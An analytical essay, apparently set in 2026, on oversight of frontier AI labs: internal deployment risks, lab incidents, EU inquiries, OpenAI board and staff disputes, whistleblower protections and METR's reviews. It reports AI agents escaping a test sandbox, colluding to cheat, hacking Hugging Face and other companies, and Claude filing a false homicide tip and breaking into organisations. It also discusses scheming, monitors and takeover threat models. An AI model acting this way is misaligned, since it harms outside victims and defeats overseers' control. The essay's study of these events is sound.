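An AI company can have a reason to release its best model late or not at all, because competitors could use the model to speed up their own research. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B. A's newest model makes its researchers 50% faster, while B's older model makes B's researchers 20% faster. If A keeps its model internal, over the next year A does 18 months of work at the old pace and B does 14.4, so A's lead grows to 9.6 months. If A sells the model and B's researchers use it too, both do 18 months of work and the lead stays at six. Keeping the model internal also hides A's progress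 from competitors and regulators. Stix and colleagues think companies may use some of their most capable systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems are in service.

Companies have not gone that far. OpenAI released two flagship models in the autumn of 2026, and both it and Anthropic need paying customers to cover their computing costs. But a company can sell good models and still keep better ones for itself. Anthropic's decision in November to pause the general release of new advanced models could widen the gap between the models it uses and the ones it sells, unless it also limits its own use of the new models.

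Models can also be more dangerous inside a company than outside it. In Apollo Research's summary of the argument, a company may give its staff a model that has weaker safeguards or has not been fully tested, and may then learn what the model can do as staff use it. The model may be able to change the company's code and reach systems that customers' copies cannot. Other AI systems may also use it, which makes its activity harder to follow. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was no public evidence on how closely companies checked these models.

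### The risks and the proposed remedies

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two dangers. One is that a company loses control of its AI. They worry particularly about scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A scheming model that helped with AI research could interfere with the training of its successor, hide copies of itself or gradually gain access to more of the company's systems. The successor could then do the same more skillfully, and staff would find each round of development harder to understand. A company might even assign such a model to safety research.

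The other danger is that a few people could gain too much power. If automated research greatly sped up progress inside one company, its leaders could build up economic and political power before any government noticed. In the extreme case, a small group could use the company's AI to carry out a coup. This scenario is speculative, and it is hard to test because it assumes outsiders would see very little until late.

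Other industries that handle dangerous materials take precautions before a product goes on sale. Stix and colleagues looked at reactor research, experimental aircraft, drugs and medical devices, but gave most attention to biological agents and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides. They consider these the most similar to AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. The rules typically require a risk assessment, limits on who can handle the material and disclosure of safety-critical information to selected people. The comparison works in one respect, since a laboratory that leaks a pathogen endangers its neighbours whether or not it sells anything. But a regulator can list dangerous toxins, whereas AI developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it.

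The report recommends several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses:

- Companies should extend their safety frameworks to internal use, and test models for scheming before staff start using them.
- They should decide who may use the most capable systems, and for what.
- A technical team should monitor internal use, and a separate board should oversee the decisions.
- Companies should give selected staff and government agencies a system card before internal deployment begins.
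- Companies and governments should plan together for emergencies.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is the company's account of the July incident. In May and June OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. It later tested their hacking ability in an environment designed to keep them off the internet, with weaker safeguards than its products have. Many AI agents working on separate problems found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another.

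The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also compromised accounts at four other companies, including the cloud provider Modal, according to *OpenAI uncovers more AI agent breakouts as hacking probe widens*, a Reuters report carried by Aaj News. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network and by 19 July had full administrator access to a group of research computers. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

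An automated alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, but there had been earlier signs. In late May one of its teams had seen cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message system. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service, and the security team opened an investigation. The investigation's leaders did not know how significant the messages were. The team fixed the weaknesses it knew of, and the tests were running again by 8 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

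This is good evidence for Apollo's claim about weaker safeguards. OpenAI already monitored most of its employees' use of coding agents and many of its training runs, but not these tests. It estimates that its monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too generous, because it is based on the monitoring OpenAI had in August, after it had studied the incident. OpenAI also found that the main model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software.

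The evidence for loss of control is more mixed. The agents took over company systems against their developer's wishes, and some of them neglected their own tasks to gain access that might help the group. But most of this activity was an attempt to pass a test, rather than a hidden long-term plan. Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI reports no interference with the training of a successor.

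It is also debatable whether this was internal deployment, because OpenAI was testing the agents rather than using them for its work. One of Apollo's remedies, a team responsible for all internal models, might have connected the signs from May with those from July. Another, a system card, would have helped less, because OpenAI was running these tests to find out what the card would need to contain.

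There is no public evidence that competition caused the incident. OpenAI says the safeguards were weaker because it needed to measure what the models could do, and it does not say that it was in a hurry. A company under less pressure might have taken longer to restart the tests in July, but that is a guess.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported that day in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and, according to Fortune (2026), found three in which Claude had reached the open internet. In each case Claude had broken into a real organisation, and neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed before the review, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI's disclosure thus helped its closest rival find a serious fault, probably without teaching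 it much about how to build a better model. It is one of the clearest examples of the kind of openness that makes competition safer.

### Anthropic's false police tip

Anthropic disclosed more incidents on 9 October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites or got around restrictions on data that required payment or special access. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effect and were much less serious than the July break-ins.

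In one case, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it came to a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, make purchases, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

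The Philadelphia police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic had chosen not to name the organisations involved, so the public learned from the police which force it was.

This incident fits Apollo's argument less well than the one at OpenAI. Stix and colleagues limited their report to highly advanced systems with broad abilities. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that Anthropic had released in October 2025, and anyone with access to it could have given it a similar task. The important factors were that a company ran it on live websites with incomplete instructions and did not notice the result. Oversight limited to secret, highly capable models would not have covered this incident.

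### How long detection and notice took

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and the police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | From 11 July | 18 July |
| Company detects it | 19 July, and links it to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 7 October |
| Company tells those affected | 20–21 July | 7 October |
| Company publishes | 21 July, with a full report on 26 August | 9 October |
| Time from event to notice | 9–10 days | 81 days |

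The date of notice in Anthropic's case comes from CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Press reports described the delay as two months, though it was closer to three. The police called the delay unacceptable.

OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of understanding what its agents had done, so most of the delay came before that point. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay, but a legal deadline for reporting incidents would not have, because such a deadline normally starts when a company knows about the incident.

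The victims also differed in their chances of discovering the problem themselves. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agent was responsible. The police had no reason to look closely at another spam message. If an agent does something that looks like ordinary human misbehaviour, the company that ran it may be the only one able to find out that an agent was responsible.

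Anthropic had a chance to find the false tip in July, when it was reviewing old tests within days of the event. But that review covered cybersecurity tests, and the tip came from a different kind of test. This probably explains part of the delay, and it shows how a company that looks only for accidents like its rival's may miss different ones of its own.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI locked away the research model behind the incident and delayed some of its training. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses software tools in tests or certain kinds of training. For its Astra models, it requires monitoring of all tool use. Staff are expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has also clarified who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, which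 addresses the confusion that arose between May and July. It is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible.

These measures did not prevent the September escape that led OpenAI to pause training again.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that Anthropic built after the July incidents. When a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent tests of unreleased models. It found that some models had taken advantage of badly configured test environments, but did not find that any had compromised an outside system. In October it turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing Claude's training to make the model less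 likely to work around an obstacle when it should stop.

Turning off internet access is probably the most burdensome of Anthropic's changes, because many customers want agents that can use the web, and Anthropic now has to test those agents offline. That makes the measure more convincing than a promise to do better, but outsiders can't check how long Anthropic keeps it in place.

### The European inquiries

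The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act since 2 August 2026. On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced that the office had sent questions to AI companies. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the questions were about the July incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. They covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

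A second round of questions covered how often such incidents had happened, how many had affected the European Union and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Both companies had replied by 24 November. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃俊凱, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed this the next day but refused to give the number of incidents.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission could open them in December or wait until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It has not found that either company broke the law. If it does, it can fine that company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever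 is higher.

The legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to them. An unnamed Commission official read the exemption more narrowly, and thought the Commission would not enforce the Act against testing itself but could act once a model had escaped and affected the European market. The official thought the July incident qualified because Hugging Face has European customers. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

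The choice between these readings affects which decisions the Act covers, as well as the size of a fine. On Scannell's reading, a company could run the most dangerous tests with no duties under the Act. On the official's reading, a company would be answerable for an escape, but if no escape happened, the law would not cover the decisions that had made one possible. Only the argument about risk assessment would cover a decision to omit monitoring before anything had gone wrong, but it is also the hardest to reconcile with an exemption for research. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 American and European laws and proposals, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than releasing a product. This broader meaning would help a regulator oversee models that employees use for their work, but it would not settle how the law treats tests.

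An investigation could also discourage disclosure. Hugging Face had already announced that someone had broken in, so OpenAI might not have been able to conceal its role for long. But nobody outside Anthropic had noticed its three break-ins, and the company is now under scrutiny partly because it searched its records and published what it found. Another company might decide not to search its records, to avoid the same scrutiny. The Commission could reduce this problem by treating prompt reports leniently and punishing companies that fail to monitor their tests.

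### Confidentiality and private reports

Companies have some good reasons not to publish everything about their internal models. One is that attackers can use the details of an incident. Anthropic left the affected organisations unnamed partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and partly because the organisations had asked not to be named. OpenAI told a supplier about one flaw in early July and published its technical report in late August, which gave the supplier several weeks to respond.

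Companies also have reason to withhold information about unreleased AI systems to protect trade secrets, and, as in Ding's model, news of what such a system did could prompt a rival to speed up. This concern is legitimate but easy to abuse, because a company can call almost any embarrassing fact about a system commercially sensitive.

Early accounts may also be wrong. In September, Anthropic revised its explanation of its July incidents. Researchers had tested whether Claude attacked real organisations because it believed that it was in a simulation. When they altered the record of one incident to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic could not have reported this result in July. OpenAI took five weeks to produce its full report, and Forlini (2026) found that it still left some matters undisclosed.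 But incomplete evidence is a poor reason to delay warning victims, and OpenAI warned Hugging Face long before it knew why its agents had behaved as they did.

Private reporting to regulators would deal with many of these concerns. Stix and colleagues propose that companies tell selected government agencies what their internal systems can do, how they tested them and what safeguards they use. They suggest governments could help with security and energy supplies in return. Ding's model also supports private reporting, provided that the reports never reach a rival. Anthropic did something similar in October, when it briefed the White House on the cases involving American agencies and notified each agency.

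A voluntary briefing, however, contains only what the company chooses to include. When the AI Office found the companies' documents inadequate, it could demand more because it had legal powers. A government that wants its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals may also be reluctant to act on a worrying report, and the public will not know that the report exists.

The Commission's refusal to say how many incidents had occurred shows that private reporting can leave the public as uninformed as before. A regulator could publish the number of incidents, their severity and how long each company took to notice them, while keeping the technical details secret. These figures would be of little use to attackers or rivals but would let outsiders judge whether companies were getting better at controlling their unreleased models.

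## OpenAI's board and staff disputes, and who inside a company can speak

Directors and employees are best placed to challenge a decision that outsiders cannot see, and both have tried at OpenAI. The directors dismissed the chief executive in 2023 and had to take him back within five days. Employees have much less power, and some have risked their shares or their jobs by speaking out.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

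In November 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI. Its board had a duty to the mission of making AGI benefit everyone, rather than to investors. On 17 November four of the six directors removed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They announced, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work.

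Investors pressed the board to reverse its decision. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on 21 November the two sides agreed that Altman would return. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors to keep a seat on the new board.

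The staff had reasons to sign the letter besides any trust in Altman. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without him. Microsoft's offer also meant that nobody who signed risked unemployment. Competition for researchers thus helped defeat the directors, who couldn't stop the staff from moving to a company without such a board. According to press reports at the time, the directors asked Dario Amodei to replace Altman and merge OpenAI with Anthropic, and Amodei declined.

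Some of the directors' reasons emerged later. In May 2024 Toner said in a podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed owning OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Toner also said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to remove her after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's conduct unfavourably with Anthropic's. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever described sending the outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Sutskever had used a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

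The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for the new board, examining more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require removal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The summary criticised the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

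This is evidence against the popular story that the board acted to stop a dangerous product. Safety may still have been at stake, because a board can't oversee safety procedures if it can't rely on what it is told about them. The full report might show whether Toner's complaint was justified. Her allegation about the fund concerned a conflict of interest, and OpenAI promised stronger rules on such conflicts when it published the summary. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman asking for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies.

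The directors may have stayed silent to protect the executives who had complained to them, or on legal advice. Their silence meant employees had to decide whether to support a chief executive they knew without being able to assess the accusation against him. More openness might not have saved the board, given how much money was at stake, but it would have given employees information to weigh against the money.

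### Contracts that forbade criticism

Employees who left OpenAI had a different reason to stay silent. In May 2024 Vox revealed that the company had been asking them to sign agreements never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Signers were also forbidden to disclose that the agreements existed, so outsiders could easily mistake their silence for contentment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI, refused to sign, even though the equity he could lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

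Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and said he was embarrassed not to have known about the terms. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that contained the relevant powers. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements. According to CapEdge, Altman later confirmed that OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the provisions for cancelling equity. Anthropic also admitted that summer that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it had started removing them in June. The publicity about OpenAI's agreements seems to have led Anthropic to improve its own.

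The revelations came as OpenAI was losing senior safety staff. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had co-led its research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May. Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. Later that month OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. Altman was a member until September, and so helped to oversee decisions he had made as chief executive.

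On 4 June eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat printed the text. The signers argued that while governments did not effectively oversee AI companies, employees were among the few people who could hold them to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from doing so. They asked companies to make four promises:

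- to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism, with trade secrets protected
- not to punish employees who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, welcomed debate and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and the new committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline met part of one request by letting employees report anonymously within the company, but neither it nor the committee gave staff an independent organisation to turn to or protected anyone who went public.

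Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signers accused OpenAI of recklessness but offered few details. CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a centre at Northwestern University, expressed disappointment that they had written about legal agreements instead of the dangers of AI. The criticism is partly unfair, because people bound by confidentiality agreements cannot easily disclose the details. But readers had to take the accusation on trust, much as OpenAI's staff had been asked to do in November.

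In July whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements could also deter employees from reporting to regulators. A senator then asked Altman for records of changes to the agreements and of employees' requests to make disclosures, according to Longterm Wiki. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns that October. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index found that OpenAI was the only company assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

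Another dispute concerned what staff could share while still working at OpenAI. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, had refused to sign the 2023 letter demanding that the board resign, and had written a memo about what he considered weak security. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said the "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal. Mowshowitz warns that Aschenbrenner's account is only one side of the story.

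### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

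OpenAI says the three could no longer be trusted with sensitive information. It first said they had mishandled such information outside established procedures. On 9 October it added that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct that included several violations. In a statement reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

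Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that they do not believe they ever exceeded their job mandates in dealing with outsiders. Each describes a different situation.

Korbak says he was told orally, never in writing, that the reason was "the way I communicated with METR". Talking to METR was part of his job. According to the letter, the investigation had no precedent, OpenAI was writing the rules for it as the work went on, and Korbak made every effort to follow the rules in force at the time.

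Balesni was trying to arrange an agreement between companies on monitorability, or how well people can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Some new designs could make models more capable but harder to monitor, and a company that rejects such a design alone may fall behind. An agreement would address this collective action problem, but nobody can negotiate one without talking to people outside the company. Balesni says directors and senior executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an article by three critics of the firings, Balesni was told that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

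Wang's case involved an executive's email account, which OpenAI had let her access for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own, and she accidentally opened a sensitive one. She told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Korbak's job could include talking to METR without allowing him to share everything or use any channel he liked. Balesni agrees that documents left the company, so the open question in his case is whether they still contained anything sensitive. But OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the three describe rules that were still changing. Dated copies of the policies would largely settle that point.

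The most specific allegation against them has come from press reports. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the firings. Their letter says OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the research organisation Redwood Research. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) gives this account and also reports that the three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy, as Sutskever did when writing to OpenAI's directors. They also erase the record that would clear an innocent person.

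Greenblatt did not work for METR, so these chats may have had little to do with what Korbak says he was told. The three also deny giving The Information the material for its 1 September article on the design of OpenAI's Astra models. They write that the article damaged their own work on monitorability. They had heard rumours that a memo meant for the board had been shared, but say nobody at OpenAI raised this with them.

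In its October statements, OpenAI did not identify the information, who received it, or which rules each researcher broke. It also did not explain whether the three cases were connected or who had approved the dismissals. METR's side of the exchanges with Korbak would help clarify what happened, as would a finding by an independent reviewer who had seen the evidence. OpenAI could give that evidence to an outside lawyer without publishing any secrets. The House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They gave the company until 13 November to reply.

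Koch emphasises the timing. On 12 September Altman had called it "a great idea" to give evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and two days before the firings OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that included a commitment to outside evaluation. The timing made the dismissals embarrassing, but it is weak evidence of a motive. A company can sincerely want evaluators and still insist on controlling what its employees tell them. No public evidence suggests that a rival's conduct influenced the decision. The more likely harm is to the remaining staff, who know that three colleagues lost their jobs but don't know exactly what to avoid.

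### When a company may keep secrets

Some confidentiality protects the public as well as the company. An employee who leaked a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would make the model available to anyone. An executive's inbox may contain other people's medical or employment records. Leaks can also help attackers and rivals. If employees leaked freely, executives would tell fewer of them what was happening, so fewer people could notice a mistake.

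A non-disparagement clause is much harder to defend than a confidentiality agreement because it mainly protects the company's reputation. A confidentiality agreement would already cover the company's secrets, and an employee can say that a company tests its models carelessly without revealing how any model works.

Contact with evaluators falls between these cases. An evaluator needs to hear from staff whose answers management has not edited, but the company needs to know what confidential information has been shared. The two could agree in advance on topics that staff may discuss freely, approved channels that keep a record, and a person who can quickly settle doubtful cases. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help OpenAI show that someone had broken them.

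### What protects an employee who speaks

The table compares the main protections for staff at American AI companies.

| Protection | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reports and hotlines | Any concern, sometimes anonymously | Managers may do nothing |
| Contracts without non-disparagement clauses | Criticism by current or former staff | Confidential information |
| California's SB 53 | Reports by safety staff about catastrophic danger or breaches of the act, made internally or to certain authorities | Most other staff, smaller dangers, and disclosures to evaluators or the press |
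| California's general whistleblower law | Reports by any employee of suspected lawbreaking, made internally or to the government | Conduct that is dangerous but legal |
| Federal securities law | Reports to the SEC of possible violations, such as misleading investors | Risks that involve no securities violation |
| The European Union's whistleblower directive | Reports of breaches of the AI Act, and in some cases public disclosure | Conduct outside the act, and most work done in America |

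Internal reports are the quickest way to prevent harm, but only if someone acts on them. According to the House Democrats, who cite the New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. If this is accurate, deadline pressure contributed to the missing safeguards, which OpenAI's account attributes to the needs of the test. The exchange does not show that a competitor had set the deadline. Constantin adds that OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar in August.

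SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, goes further than older laws by protecting employees who report a danger even if it isn't illegal. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must also be specific and substantial, and come from a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Poor monitoring of a test might not qualify until something had gone badly wrong. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting process, update the employee who made the report every month and brief their directors every quarter, which should make it harder for executives to suppress a warning.

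Korbak and Balesni probably held the kind of job this protection covers, but SB 53 doesn't list METR as a recipient of protected reports, and their letter doesn't describe a report to a public authority. If either of them could show that a protected report contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired that person anyway. Without that showing, a California employer can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason.

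Securities law may become more useful as AI companies sell shares to the public. An employee who knows that a prospectus misstates a company's safety record can report it to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. Companies are not allowed to use confidentiality agreements to prevent such reports. But if a prospectus accurately discloses a serious danger, the employee has no misstatement to report.

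### Leaving or staying

Employees who find these channels inadequate can resign. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports wrote that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. A resignation shows that an informed person has lost confidence, but outsiders need details to judge whether the person's concerns are justified.

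On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, published the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. One argument for leaving is that a company may have to slow down if it loses researchers it cannot easily replace. Respected safety staff also make a company look more trustworthy to recruits and politicians, whether or not its leaders follow their advice. Someone who leaves can criticise the company more freely if the exit agreement allows it.

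The argument for staying is that if careful employees leave, the company will probably continue with less careful people in their place. Evan Hubinger has remained at Anthropic despite estimating the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Insiders can find faults before a release, and OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. Former employees soon lose touch with what the newest models can do. Staying is less useful if executives ignore warnings, and an employee with valuable shares has a financial reason to believe that executives are listening.

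Leike joined Anthropic, which may have pushed OpenAI to compete harder for safety researchers but also strengthened another frontier developer. Employees can also pressure a company together without resigning. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July petition for slower AI development. The 2023 letter is still the clearest example of what staff can achieve when nearly all of them threaten to leave at once, but its signers had another well-paid job waiting. Employees who want to leave the frontier companies altogether would give up much more.

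## METR's review of Anthropic, and evaluators inside companies

Employees who warn the public about their own company may lose their jobs. An outside evaluator has less to lose, but usually sees only what the company agrees to show. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has been checking Anthropic's accounts of its own risks since at least October 2025, when it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A year later, Anthropic gave a METR team access much like an employee's. METR has exposed errors and told the public things Anthropic had left out, but it cannot stop Anthropic from using or releasing a model.

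### What outside scrutiny has turned up

In August 2026, while gathering test records for METR, Anthropic noticed some that its July search for break-ins had missed. These records contained a fourth break-in, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed. A first scan of roughly 481 million records picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed more closely. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

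METR's planned review of the files led Anthropic to find the fourth break-in itself. The wider search is less reassuring than its size suggests, because Anthropic ran it alone and relied on Claude to judge Claude's conduct.

In a review published in May, METR (2026) identified an error in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had surveyed people who used its model and had counted one missing answer as a "no". The survey was small, so a single answer mattered. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered AI that fully automates research but had overlooked AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the report, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

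Anthropic sometimes revises a report in response to a review. It gave METR two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, of its report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work. METR (2026) published a review of each and expected Anthropic to bring the public report into line with the second version. Because METR also published its opinion of the original, readers could see what had needed correcting.

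### How Anthropic's policy arranges a review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires reviewers to have experience testing for dangerous capabilities and to know how such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and managers also must not be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone at the company. Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them.

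Anthropic sends the reviewers its risk report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust. It may remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, so commercially sensitive passages normally stay in. It asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will normally have approved the report, so a full review comes too late to inform their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report.

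The reviewers assess whether the report gives enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks. They also assess whether Anthropic has good reasons for its redactions in the public version, whether it has weighed those reasons fairly against the public's interest in knowing, and whether anything it removed is relevant to a disagreement. They must keep details such as a model's size and design secret, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

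This procedure is compulsory only if the trust asks for a review, or if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version has significant redactions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each decide that the redactions are significant, and at least 200 employees see the full report and could object.

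The August risk report did not meet the first condition, because Anthropic did not think its models had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's November declaration may make the next review compulsory, if the next report covers a model that meets the threshold. That report is due by mid-February 2027.

### METR's review of October 2026

In its August report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Like Apollo Research, Anthropic is particularly concerned about models used inside the company, which could tamper with their successors or with evidence of whether those successors are safe. METR reviewed the claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from such behaviour was low.

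Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of the report and did not have the access to Anthropic's systems that METR's embedded team was then starting to receive. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company and say their conclusions did not change.

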